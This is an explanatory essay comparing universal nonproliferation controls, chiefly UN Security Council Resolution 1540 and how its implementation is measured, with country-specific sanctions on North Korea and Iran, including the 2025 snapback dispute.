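# Universal versus country-specific rules for controlling dangerous materials and capabilities

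## Rules that bind every state and rules that single out countries

Governments restrict trade in goods and know-how that could help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Most of these items are dual-use, meaning that they have civilian as well as military uses, such as machine tools, pumps, chemicals, software and the knowledge of how to run a plant. Banning all trade in them would cripple ordinary industry, so governments have to sort acceptable buyers from dangerous ones. They do this in two main ways. They can oblige every state to control access on its own territory, as the UN Security Council did in 2004 with Resolution 1540. Or they can deny supplies to named countries through sanctions or export controls, which are legal requirements to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad. Most export controls, including those that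 the United States has placed on advanced AI chips since 2022, single out countries in this way.

### One machine, three kinds of rule

Suppose a manufacturer in Flanders, the northern region of Belgium, sells a computer-controlled milling machine to an engineering firm overseas, and the crate changes ships at a port in a third country. The machine cuts hard metal precisely enough to make parts for aircraft or for a uranium centrifuge, so machine tools have their own entries on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of exporting states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, circulates the group's documents, including a note on the members' amendments to those entries (IAEA, 2006).

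A universal rule binds every state in the same words, whatever its record or alliances. The UN Security Council, in *Resolution 1540* (2004), required all states to control the export, transit, trans-shipment (passage through an intermediate country on the way to the destination) and re-export of weapons-related materials, to check end users and to penalise violations. Belgium, whose regions handle licensing, must therefore have a working licence system. The port state needs laws that let it control a crate that is only passing through, and the receiving state must account for the machine, secure it and control any resale abroad. These duties do not forbid the sale, and they are the same whatever the buyer's nationality. States have some choice in how they meet them. The European Union's dual-use regulation, as set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*, allows national authorities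 to stop listed goods in transit if the goods may be meant for such weapons, but does not oblige them to.

A country-specific rule names the states it applies to, or the companies based in them. If the Flemish firm's customer is in Pyongyang, UN Security Council *Resolution 2397* (2017) applies. It requires all UN members to prohibit the direct or indirect supply of industrial machinery to North Korea through their territory, by their nationals, or on their ships and aircraft. The manufacturer may not sell the machine, and the port state must stop the shipment, whatever assurances the receiving state gives. The paragraph containing the ban defines the machinery by whole chapters of the international customs code and excepts only spare parts for the safe operation of civilian passenger aircraft. A customs officer can therefore apply the ban using the tariff heading and the destination, without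 measuring how finely the machine cuts.

A status-based rule restricts any state that fails a stated condition, such as belonging to a treaty or accepting inspections. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines for dual-use trade, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), are partly status-based and name no target country. Before licensing the machine's export, a member government should consider whether the receiving state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or a regional equivalent, and whether it has accepted safeguards (IAEA accounting and inspections) on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The government should also obtain the end user's statement of where and how the machine will be used, and an assurance that neither the machine nor any copy will serve a nuclear explosive or an uninspected part of the nuclear fuel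 cycle. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should secure the right to approve any resale to a third country. The port state has no role unless it is also a member.

These guidelines treat a state's treaty status as one factor among several, so a state outside the treaty does not face an automatic ban on machine tools. The firm prohibition depends on how the machine will be used. Members should not license it for a nuclear explosive, or for uninspected fuel-cycle work, in a state without recognised nuclear weapons. The IAEA (2022) has since circulated a further revision.

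### How an export licence works

Exporters encounter most of these rules when applying for a licence. The United States Code of Federal Regulations (2019) reduces the matter to five questions: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it and what else they do. The last question matters because conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project can rule out a deal.

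The *CCL Index* is a guide to the control list kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency of the US Commerce Department. It has separate lines for complete machine tools, their spindles and their position sensors. The exporter then compares the item's classification number with a chart of countries to see whether the destination requires a licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). The firearms entry in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists several reasons for control, including national security, regional stability and anti-terrorism, and ties most of them to a column of the chart. It also adds a separate licence requirement for certain firearms going to China, so a single entry contains both a general test and a rule for a named country.

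European law requires authorisation to export any item on the EU list from the Union, whatever its destination. The destination matters at the next step, because a general authorisation can cover sales to certain favoured countries without an individual application. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, an official summary, traces the list to internationally agreed controls. A technical threshold that diplomats settle in a supplier group can therefore become binding law for EU exporters.

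Controls based on the end user and end use cover items that are not on the list. American exporters must screen their customers against lists of barred or restricted parties, and even low-technology consumer goods may need a licence if the buyer is on such a list or has a forbidden purpose. An end-use control is a licence requirement that depends on what the buyer will do with an item, whatever the destination. In the European Union, this requirement depends on what the exporter knows. If the authorities have told a manufacturer that an unlisted machine may be meant for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, the manufacturer needs a licence. If the manufacturer has found this out for itself, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require one. Member states may also require a licence wherever the exporter has grounds for suspicion, and the Official Journal of the European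 Union (2026) records that both Flanders and Wallonia have done so. An exporter's suspicion can therefore create a legal duty in some member states but not in others.

All of this depends heavily on what buyers declare. Diversion, which means moving an item from its declared buyer or country to a forbidden one, begins with a declaration that looks valid.

### Where the authority comes from

A treaty binds the states that join it. The main ones here are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Ahlström points out in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, an analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that governments drafted them chiefly to stop weapons spreading from state to state. Only the chemical treaty sets out a detailed duty for states to pass criminal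 laws that apply to private people. Reopening the other two to add one would have risked years of negotiation.

The Security Council can act faster. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it may identify a threat to peace and order measures against it, and member states have agreed in advance to carry out its decisions. Those obligations prevail over conflicting treaties. States must act when the Council "decides" something, but when it "calls upon" them to act, it only recommends. In Resolution 1540, the Council decided that states must have export controls but merely called upon them to develop control lists where necessary, although licensing officers can do little without such lists. Before 2001, the Council had used Chapter VII mainly against particular threats in particular places. Lawyers and governments have disagreed about whether it may also set general rules for all states, as it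 did on terrorism in 2001 and on weapons materials in 2004.

Supplier groups have no such power. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had 48 member governments in 2019, including China, Russia and the United States. Members promise one another to apply common guidelines through their national laws. Because the arrangement is informal, they can change a control list quickly. Countries outside the groups have no vote, and some have long complained that the groups put denying access ahead of peaceful trade.

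A single state can also extend its law abroad. The US rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. If the milling machine had come from Ohio, its buyer might need the US government's permission to resell it, even if the buyer's own government had no objection.

### Who must act, who is denied and who is punished

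Few regimes are purely universal or purely country-specific, because a rule can be universal in one respect and selective in another. Resolution 2397, for example, requires every UN member to deny goods to one country. Someone who praises "universal" controls may mean that they bind every state or that they name no target, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

| Regime | Who must act | Target of denial | Target of punishment |
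|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | Every state | Non-state actors above all, though its export controls reach further | People and firms that break national law; no set penalty for a negligent state |
| Resolution 2397 | Every UN member | North Korea | Listed people and firms, and ships in forbidden trade |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group dual-use guidelines | Member governments | Weapons work and uninspected nuclear activity, with treaty status as a factor | Exporters, under national law |
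| US export regulations | Exporters and re-exporters of items under US jurisdiction | Certain destinations, listed parties and prohibited uses | People and firms, which can lose access to US goods |

Regimes also use each other's rules. In 2006 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made effective export controls a factor in licensing. Under its current guidelines, suppliers consider whether a recipient's failure to maintain the controls identified in Resolution 1540 creates a risk that goods will be passed on to others. A state with lax port controls may therefore find it harder to buy machine tools, although the Security Council never set that penalty. European law also combines universal and country-specific rules. Its end-use control on unlisted goods for military purposes applies when the destination is under an arms embargo, so a general rule takes effect through a list of countries.

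### Denying terrorists and denying governments

Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state. Motive doesn't matter, so the definition covers traffickers who want money as well as terrorists, as Ahlström notes. His example of such traffickers is the private network of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, exposed in 2003. Khan's customers included governments, so in his case the two aims begin to overlap.

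Terrorist groups and governments seeking dangerous technology call for different responses. If the engineering firm that ordered the milling machine is a front for a terrorist group, the receiving government is probably on the exporter's side. It has police, customs records and its own reasons to act, and outsiders can help by training its officials. If the firm is buying for that government's secret centrifuge programme, outsiders cannot rely on those officials, because they work for the government that wants the machine. Better locks and inventories will not keep the machine from a state that controls them, so the remaining options are outside inspection or a refusal to sell.

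People who work on Resolution 1540 disagree about its aim. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* describes it as a measure to keep weapons from non-state actors. *UNSCR 1540 Ten Years On* (2014), a conference record from the London policy institute Chatham House, reports that several participants objected that talk of terrorism had crowded out what they saw as the resolution's main purpose, non-proliferation more broadly. A separate Chatham House paper takes a middle position, that the resolution would mainly affect non-state actors but that the domestic controls it requires also cover dealings with states. Much of the argument over universal and country-specific rules comes from treating these aims as one. A universal duty may still work against thieves even if a government builds a bomb despite it, and a successful embargo on one government doesn't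 show that laboratories elsewhere are secure.

### The case for each design, and four ways to test it

Supporters of universal rules argue that a trafficker needs only one port where nobody checks, so even a state with no nuclear industry matters. In 2006, the Security Council committee that oversees Resolution 1540 warned that without uniform implementation some territories could become "proliferation pathways". Supporters also claim a political advantage, because the same rules apply to all states, whatever their wealth or alliances, and no government is publicly labelled a suspect. For this reason, some practitioners at the Chatham House conference insisted that Resolution 1540 is not a sanctions resolution.

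The argument for country-specific rules is that some countries pose more danger than others and inspectors are few. The UN Security Council singled out North Korea in 2017 after a missile launch that violated nine earlier resolutions. States can justify a ban on trading ordinary machinery with a government with that record, though nobody would accept such a ban for world trade as a whole. Status-based rules also let a state improve its position by signing a treaty or admitting inspectors.

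Four tests can be used to compare the regimes on these claims. The first is coverage, meaning which actors, goods and routes a rule applies to. A rule may bind every state but omit important items. It may also describe the goods in great detail but bind only the members of a group, as a supplier group's guidelines do.

States implement a rule by passing laws, training staff, carrying out inspections and prosecuting violators. Official reports are weak evidence of implementation because a ministry can report a law that nobody enforces. The Chatham House record describes a border between two African states where an unguarded road ran right beside the one with the checkpoint.

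How a determined buyer evades a rule in force tends to depend on the rule's design. A ban on a named country encourages buyers to declare a false destination, an end-use control encourages them to declare a false purpose, and a universal duty leads traffickers to look for a state that has neglected it. Governments anticipate some of these methods. For example, the nuclear suppliers' list covers second-hand machines as well as new ones, and its notes warn against hiding a controlled component inside uncontrolled equipment.

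Acceptance is whether states, including those that had no say in drafting a rule, regard it as legitimate. It is the hardest of the four to observe. Ahlström proposes the level of implementation as a practical indicator, but he concedes that states may stay silent for practical as well as political reasons, particularly when silence has no consequences for them. The indicator can also overstate acceptance, since a government may enforce a rule it resents because its firms cannot risk losing their suppliers.

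## Resolution 1540 and its duty on every state to keep weapons materials from non-state actors

Until the attacks on the United States in September 2001, governments mostly treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a problem between states. Ahlström recounts that private groups stayed off the diplomatic agenda even after the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo attacked people in Tokyo with nerve agent in 1995. In September 2003 President George W. Bush urged the Security Council to adopt a resolution calling on every UN member to criminalise proliferation, enact strict export controls and secure sensitive materials inside its borders. American diplomats negotiated a draft with the other permanent members, and the Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004 after seven months of talks.

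### The Khan network and the case for binding everyone

In late 2003, while the talks were under way, governments learned that Abdul Qadeer Khan's network had been selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea and dealing with vendors and middlemen. The revelations raised fears that al-Qaida might have bought from the same people, according to *Expert Group of the 1540 Committee*, part of the International Peace Institute's guide to UN counter-terrorism bodies. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. The Stimson Center's case study *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* places the confession in a longer trend, in which manufacturers, shippers and brokers were increasingly selling weapons-related goods and know-how to interested governments. Governments had been worried about private buyers since the attacks of 2001, and the Khan case made them worry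 about private sellers too.

An embargo works poorly against sellers of this kind. Suppose a broker is supplying a secret centrifuge programme in an embargoed country. He orders metal from one country, pays a workshop in a second to make it into rotor parts, and has a warehouse repack the crates in the free-trade zone of a third, which the shipping papers list as the destination. If the second and third countries have no licensing law, the workshop and the warehouse have broken no local rule, and the metal exporter has sold to an ordinary-looking customer. Other governments could blacklist those two countries, but that would punish officials who may have known nothing, and the broker could move to a fourth country. Because nobody can predict which gaps in national law a trafficker will use, there is a case for requiring every state to close them.

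The other tools available in 2003 reached fewer countries. Supplier groups extended their guidelines to cover private buyers, but the guidelines applied only to members. The United States had also launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a voluntary arrangement among invited states to stop suspect shipments.

### What the text requires

Paragraph 1 forbids states to give any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use these weapons or their means of delivery. Ahlström reads "any form of support" to include money and dual-use goods as well as finished weapons, which makes the ban much wider than those in the non-proliferation treaties.

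Paragraph 2 requires each state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on its territory. Many governments told the Security Council's monitoring committee that they already had such laws, but the committee disagreed that much of the legislation they cited met the requirement. Some cited export controls, which do not cover someone who makes a toxin at home and never ships it. Others cited laws implementing weapons treaties between states, or new anti-terrorism laws, which do not cover traffickers who work for money.

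Paragraph 3 asks for the most work, and it is not limited to non-state actors. It has four parts:

- (a) accounting for weapons-related items and securing them, so that the state knows what it has and would notice a loss;
- (b) physical protection, such as guards and barriers;
- (c) border controls and law enforcement against trafficking;
- (d) export and trans-shipment controls, with checks on end users and penalties for violators.

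According to the committee, the requirement in (a) and (b) is direct and binding on all states, whatever they currently hold. Some countries with no nuclear or chemical industry have apparently thought that it did not concern them.

The definitions leave the reach of paragraph 3 uncertain. "Related materials" means items covered by relevant treaties and "arrangements", but the resolution does not identify these or specify which control list a government should use. The definition of "means of delivery" sets no minimum range or payload, so even a small rocket could qualify, but it includes only systems specially designed to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Since the biological and chemical treaties already prohibit such systems for the weapons they cover, Ahlström concludes that few existing systems other than nuclear ones meet the definition.

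Paragraph 5 is a saving clause, under which nothing in the resolution is to conflict with the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties or change the responsibilities of the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Without it, a supplier could have argued that the resolution, as a Chapter VII decision, overrode a treaty member's claim to peaceful technology. The preamble still gives slightly more weight to controls. It repeats the treaties' provision that controls should not hamper peaceful cooperation, but adds that peaceful goals should not serve as a cover for proliferation.

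Paragraph 7 recognises that some states will need help and invites others to offer it. This provision was partly a concession to governments that had complained about the burden. Resolution 1373, the Council's 2001 resolution on terrorism, had no equivalent provision.

Two further paragraphs show the limits of what the Council would accept. Paragraph 8 calls on states to promote universal membership and full implementation of the weapons treaties. Several governments resented that it leaves out disarmament by the states that already have such weapons. Paragraph 10 recommends cooperation against trafficking. The United States had wanted it to authorise the seizure of weapons in transit, because a 2002 incident involving the ship *So San* had shown how little international law allowed on the high seas. The other members refused, and the final wording keeps any such action within existing law.

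### Two undefined adjectives and no penalty

The resolution repeatedly requires "appropriate" and "effective" measures but never defines either word. The diplomats also published no record of their negotiations, which lawyers would normally consult when a text is unclear. Each government therefore decides for itself how strong fences must be, how long prison sentences should last and how many licensing officers are enough. The International Peace Institute confirms that the resolution's committee sets no standards and only encourages states to share experience.

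This has slowed efforts to turn the text into rules that an official could apply. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider preparing a technical reference guide, but for years no guide followed. The committee has since published its first voluntary guide on national export controls, over twenty years after states became obliged to have such controls. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), the newsletter of the UN disarmament office's support unit for the resolution, dates the publication to between August 2025 and March 2026. Model laws from civil society groups filled part of the gap, and the Stimson Center credits them with giving the two adjectives some shared meaning.

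A state that ignores the resolution faces no set penalty. In April 2006, eighteen months after the reporting deadline, 62 states had still not reported, and the Council adopted a second resolution under Chapter VII. Ahlström noticed that, oddly, its binding decisions required the committee to continue and intensify its work, while the Council only asked the 62 states again to report "without delay" and set no new deadline.

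### The committee, the matrix and the search for donors

All fifteen members of the Security Council sit on the 1540 Committee, which adopts a proposal if no member objects. The Council created the committee for two years and has repeatedly extended its mandate. A Group of Experts does the detailed work. The first experts started in February 2005, and a 2011 resolution formally established the group.

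The experts' main tool is the matrix, a form that breaks the resolution into separate requirements. It had 382 fields for each country when the International Peace Institute described it. The experts complete it from the state's own report, other official government sources and information from intergovernmental bodies. If the state agrees, the committee posts the result online, and the government can correct or update it. Some countries then began to use the form as a template for their own reports, while others complained that it was too complicated.

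The experts are not allowed to use the matrix to tell a government what to do first. According to the Stimson Center, they have no agreed mandate to approach a state without an invitation, and they cannot suggest how a particular country could best carry out the resolution, because all its parts officially have equal weight. The committee has never had a structured way of assessing risk. A country with a busy port and weak customs therefore gets the same form as a landlocked country with no chemical industry, and neither gets official advice about which items on it matter most. In practice, a government starts with what it already cares about or what a donor will fund.

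The committee has little money of its own to give, and instead tries to match states that need help with donors. Under procedures adopted in 2010, it passes each state's request to suitable donors within a week. In a 2024 commentary for the resolution's twentieth anniversary, the Stimson Center reported that states still found it difficult to get technical help through this channel and that attempts to reform it had stalled.

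Costa Rica has been drafting a national action plan, a voluntary document in which a government sets out what it will change to implement Resolution 1540. A regional body ran the first workshop in August 2025. The UN disarmament office organised the second in April 2026 with German funding, and more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions took part. Bringing those offices together may be as useful as the plan itself, since customs, health, trade and foreign ministries each handle part of the work and may seldom consult one another. Such plans are still uncommon. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2022) counted 46 of them from 38 states over fifteen years.

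### What the reviews count

The simplest measure of implementation is whether a state has reported at all. Of 191 UN members, 59 met the first deadline in October 2004. By April 2006, 129 had reported, and by April 2011 all but 24 had. The committee had first reports from 185 states in November 2022, and that number had not changed by March 2026.

Reports differ greatly in content. In its first substantive review, in 2006, the committee counted how many states claimed each kind of measure in the 129 reports it had received. The table gives some of the results, as Ahlström reports them.

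| Measure reported by April 2006 | States |
|---|---|
| Some export controls on weapons-related items | 80 |
| Legal framework for border control | 77 |
| Penalties linked to export control law | 69 |
| End-use controls | 49 |
| Controls on technology sent without physical goods | 38 |
| Law against non-state actors acquiring means of delivery | 36 |
| Controls on financial services linked to exports | 16 |
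| Accounting or protection measures for means of delivery | 14 |
| Controls on transport services linked to exports | 9 |

Two years after Resolution 1540 made export controls on weapons-related materials compulsory, fewer than half of UN members said they had any. Far fewer reported controls on finance and transport, although brokers can hardly move goods without banks and carriers. The committee also found that many of the safety measures states reported came from workplace health or environmental laws, which do not necessarily prevent theft.

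Later reviews summarised the matrix as a single figure for global implementation. In the review that ended in 2022, that figure was 56 per cent, about 6 points higher than in 2016. At that pace, roughly one point a year, the matrix would not be full until the 2060s.

The reviewers' 56 per cent is the share of matrix fields, across all countries, that contain an entry, as the Stimson Center's anniversary commentary explains. An export law counts as an entry whether the licensing office has fifty staff or none. The figure can also rise without any change in practice, for instance when an expert finds an old statute that nobody had mentioned before. Critics were already calling this "paper compliance" in the resolution's first years.

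The count can also understate how much dangerous trade is controlled. Each country's fields carry the same weight, so an empty row for a Pacific island lowers the average as much as one for a major chemical exporter. Ahlström points out that the states that had reported by 2006 accounted for the overwhelming majority of trade in the relevant goods. The share of dangerous trade that passes through some kind of licensing system is therefore probably well above 56 per cent, though the matrix does not record how much of that licensing would catch a competent smuggler.

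Peer review would give better evidence, because officials from one country can visit another and see how its controls work in practice. Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan reviewed one another in 2017. Such reviews happen only at a state's request, and few states have requested one.

### Capacity or willingness

Supporters of the resolution tend to attribute gaps in its implementation to a lack of capacity, which training and money can remedy. Another explanation is that some governments see little to gain from the controls, and training does not change that. There is evidence for both explanations.

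More than half of the states that had not reported by 2006 were in Africa, and many of the rest were small Pacific islands. Most had joined the weapons treaties and had no obvious reason to protect traffickers. This pattern fits a shortage of lawyers and officials better than resistance. A 2020 survey of national contact points, the officials each government names to deal with the committee, also fits that explanation better. The survey went to the contact points of 105 states, but only 34 replied. Many of those 34 had trouble with reporting and were unsure what their role was, and those who did not reply were probably no better informed.

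In 2006 the committee found implementation most promising for chemical weapons. Ahlström gives much of the credit to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which had been running an action plan to get national laws passed. The chemical treaty also sets out in detail the laws its members must pass, which probably helped. Governments seem to do better when they have a specific law to pass and someone keeps asking about it.

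Limited capacity cannot be the only explanation, though, because many of the same governments had completed a similar task faster. Resolution 1373, adopted two weeks after the attacks of September 2001, also required every state to report, and 112 had done so by the end of that year. Resolution 1540 gave states six months, and 59 reported in that time. Its subject is more technical, so the comparison is imperfect, but the urgency of late 2001 surely explains part of the difference. By 2026, six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had passed export control laws. UNODA presents this as considerable progress over a decade, but the other five had still not passed such laws twenty-two years after the Council made the controls compulsory.

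The states with the fullest controls in 2006 were mainly members of the supplier groups. They had the capacity to apply controls, including trained licensing officers. They also had an interest in doing so, because they made the goods, had already agreed to the controls and valued their standing with other suppliers. Since the same states had both capacity and interest, these figures cannot show how much each contributes. Donors have sometimes avoided the question by offering help that a government would want anyway, such as better customs systems, which bring development benefits and also meet some of the resolution's requirements.

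### Gaps that a trafficker can use

When some states neglect a universal duty, the broker in the earlier example can still route goods through them. The committee warned in 2006 that few states controlled the transfer, trans-shipment or re-export of dual-use items, and that the growing use of free-trade zones made this gap easier to exploit.

North Korea gets round controls with the help of lawyers, accountants and other professionals who arrange trade and finance, according to a 2021 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, cited by the Stimson Center. Many countries regulate banks to prevent this, but not these intermediaries. An accountant who sets up a front company may never handle a controlled item or the money that pays for it.

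Private firms close some of these gaps for their own reasons. The logistics group DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, told the UN's 1540 staff in March 2026 that it screens shipments, customers and vendors everywhere, including against the sanctions lists of the UN, the United States and the European Union. The carrier may therefore check a parcel better than the customs service of the country it leaves. But much of that screening consists of checking names against lists, which will not include a new front company. Putting Resolution 1540 into practice therefore relies partly on lists of particular targets, even though the resolution itself names none.

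### Why a quiet record proves little

No non-state actor has detonated a nuclear weapon since 2004. The first reason not to credit the resolution for this is that none had done so before 2004 either. Such an event is so rare that a long period without one is likely whether or not controls are good.

Twenty-two years without such an attack is only weak evidence that the resolution has reduced the risk. If the chance of an attack without the resolution had been 2 per cent a year, the chance of twenty-two years without one would be 0.98 to the power of 22, or about 64 per cent. If the resolution had halved the yearly risk to 1 per cent, that chance would be about 80 per cent. This record is therefore only about a quarter more likely if the resolution halved the risk than if it did nothing. The 2 per cent figure is invented, but a smaller and perhaps more realistic one would make the two cases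 even harder to tell apart.

Intelligence work, pressure on terrorist groups and security at nuclear sites also changed after 2001. Some terrorists may have given up on such weapons because they are difficult to make. A single attack would not prove the resolution useless either, since the resolution might have stopped others. Better evidence would come from earlier stages, such as thefts revealed by an inventory, licences refused by an official, or test shipments stopped by customs. Ahlström wrote in 2007 that nobody could judge the resolution's success without a direct survey of compliance and of the reasons for failure. The committee's reviews of matrix entries do not provide such a survey.

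### Who may legislate for the world

The dispute over the resolution's legitimacy began before its adoption. Because the permanent members had negotiated the draft in a small circle, other governments asked for an open meeting, which the Council held on 22 April 2004. Most delegations that spoke agreed with the substance, and most had reservations about a procedure in which fifteen states would write general obligations for all the others. India objected that the Council was both defining the non-proliferation regime and supervising it, and asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" Some governments added that their parliaments would have to pass laws specified by an outside body, without first having the say they would have over a treaty.

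Lawyers soon debated whether the Security Council may impose general obligations on states, and Talmon and Marschik both published papers in 2005 with "world legislator" in the title. On the strict view, Chapter VII covers only particular threats in particular places. Ahlström replies that this limit comes from the Council's past practice, not from the Charter. Article 39 does not define "threat to the peace", and the Council has wide discretion over what counts as one. Article 41's list of measures the Council may order, such as cutting economic relations, is open-ended. On this reading, the Charter does not clearly rule out a general obligation.

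A narrower objection, which is harder to dismiss, is some scholars' view that the Council may disarm a particular aggressor, as it did Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but may not set arms rules for every state. They reason that the Charter gives the Council and the General Assembly only the power to make recommendations on the general regulation of armaments, and that the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that states are bound only by limits on armaments they have accepted. Defenders can answer that Resolution 1540 regulates what private people may do and does not restrict governments' weapons. That answer works well for paragraphs 1 and 2 but is less convincing for paragraph 3, whose controls also cover trade between states.

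No court has ruled on whether the Council exceeded its powers, but governments' actions since 2004 have made the dispute much less heated. Ahlström cites Marschik's argument that a resolution beyond the Council's powers can still become acceptable if members behave as though it were valid. The Council has renewed the committee's mandate several times, including a unanimous ten-year renewal in April 2011. India, which had earlier asked who would monitor the monitors, held an elected seat that year and voted for the renewal. It now runs an annual training course on the resolution with the UN. In February 2026 the course brought more than 20 officials from nine countries, mostly in Africa and Asia, to India's customs academy.

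A unanimous vote of fifteen states does not amount to the consent of 193, and a government may send an official to a course simply because the course is useful. The other half of the defence is that the resolution leaves states discretion. A parliament that must pass an "appropriate" law keeps most of its freedom, and a state that fails to pass one faces no penalty. Such vague adjectives make implementation hard to measure, but they also made the duty easier to accept, which is partly why governments have tolerated the Council as a legislator. A stricter text might not have survived the open meeting of April 2004.

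### A universal committee without a chair

By 2026 few states openly opposed the resolution. At the Council's annual briefing on 16 March, every member said it remained important. By then 157 states had named national contact points, up from 123 in 2020, and the committee had taken part in 26 outreach events in a year. The committee must complete its next comprehensive review by December 2027. It agreed on a method in December 2025 and then asked governments to send updated information for their matrices by the end of May.

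The committee that oversees the resolution was understaffed and divided. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a preview of the March briefing from an independent organisation that follows the Council, noted that the committee's Group of Experts had six members and three vacancies. The committee had no chair, so the United States gave the briefing as that month's Council president. The United States wanted the committee to supervise the experts less closely, while Russia insisted on strict direction. American diplomats complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings, where they might have met the officials they are supposed to help.

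The 1540 Committee lacked a chair because of an unrelated dispute over sanctions on Iran. Council members fill the chairs of all their committees as a single package, and in 2026 they could not agree whether to include the committee that oversees those sanctions. Russia and China said the sanctions had ended and the committee no longer existed. Britain, France and the United States said both had been restored. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes a compromise, brokered by Colombia, that would have settled the Iran chair separately. It failed because it required the Iran committee to meet, and Russia and China were unwilling to recognize the committee.

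In August the ten elected members and the five due to join in January jointly protested that this was the longest such delay in the Council's history (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). The chairs were still vacant in mid-September (The National, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*). Each month's Council president handled the urgent business of every committee in addition to their own duties. This allowed the 1540 Committee to continue its programme, but it was preparing a review of 193 countries without a chair and with a third of its expert posts empty. Although Resolution 1540 names no country, the committee that oversees it depends on governments that were deadlocked over sanctions on Iran.

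## United Nations sanctions on Iran and North Korea

The dispute that left the 1540 Committee without a chair concerns country-specific sanctions, a different kind of Security Council rule from Resolution 1540. In late 2006, two and a half years after adopting that resolution, the Council imposed sanctions on North Korea and then on Iran. In both countries the government ran the programme that worried other states, so the Council ordered all other states to stop supplying the programme.

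### How the Council sanctions a country

A sanctions resolution names a state and sets out what that state must do. Resolution 1737, adopted in December 2006, ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. It also required all UN members to withhold a list of nuclear and missile goods, most of it taken from the supplier groups' lists. An annex named the people and companies whose assets states had to freeze.

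A committee of all fifteen Council members runs each regime. It can add names to the sanctions list or remove them, and it can allow exemptions, such as payments for food from a frozen account. The Iran committee must report to the Council every 90 days. Later resolutions gave each committee a panel of experts, who trace shipments and money. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, a British statement to the General Assembly, describes such panels as advising on sanctions, reporting on evasion and assisting the committee.

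Resolution 1540 gives officials much less specific guidance than sanctions do. It never defines "appropriate" controls, whereas a customs officer can look up a company on a sanctions list. A sanctions panel can name the ship, bank or ministry that it thinks broke the rules, while the 1540 experts may not tell a government what to fix first. Sanctions also have a condition for ending, since the target can in principle comply and ask for relief. Resolution 1540 has no such condition because its duties were not imposed in response to anyone's misconduct.

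### Iran and the deal of 2015

The Council tightened the Iran sanctions in steps. Resolution 1747 (2007) banned Iranian arms exports. Resolution 1929 (2010) barred states from selling Iran heavy weapons such as tanks, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and created the panel of experts. Russia and China voted for all of these measures.

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the five permanent members of the Council, Germany and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which lifted the earlier measures but allowed for their return. The sanctions committee and its panel stopped work. In their place, one Council member each year served as facilitator and reported every six months. Mythen (2022) explained this arrangement in *Fourteenth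 Six-month Report of the Facilitator* when he held the post for Ireland.

### How snapback got round the veto

Council resolutions need nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Once the Council had lifted the sanctions, Russia or China could therefore have blocked any attempt to restore them, and the Western governments would not grant relief on those terms. The negotiators solved the problem by changing what the Council would vote on. The procedure, known as snapback, has four steps:

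1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council that another participant has seriously failed to perform its commitments.
2. A thirty-day period begins, in which the Council must vote on a resolution to *continue* the relief. If no member proposes one, the Council's president must.
3. That resolution also needs nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member that wants the sanctions back can block it.
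4. If the thirty days pass without a resolution, the old sanctions apply again automatically.

A Russian or Chinese veto is useless under this procedure, because either country would be vetoing a text that it wants to pass.

France, Germany and Britain sent their notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only four Council members voted to continue the relief, so the resolution failed without a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal to extend the relief by six months (UN News, *Resolution to avoid ‘snapback’ of UN sanctions on Iran fails*, 2025). The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 28 September, when it was still the evening of 27 September in New York, so accounts give both dates. Britain later told the Council that six resolutions had come back into force, according to a United Nations transcript.

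### Why Russia and China reject the result

Russia and China say that the three European governments had no right to use the snapback clause in Resolution 2231. Iran's deputy ambassador made the same case at the General Assembly, in a speech that the Iranian newspaper *Kayhan* printed in full. He argued that the three had broken their own commitments under the deal and so lacked standing to complain, and that the Council's failure to act in September 2025 could not validate an invalid step. If that is right, Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025. Russia's ambassador drew this conclusion in Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions* and called the sanctions committee illegitimate.

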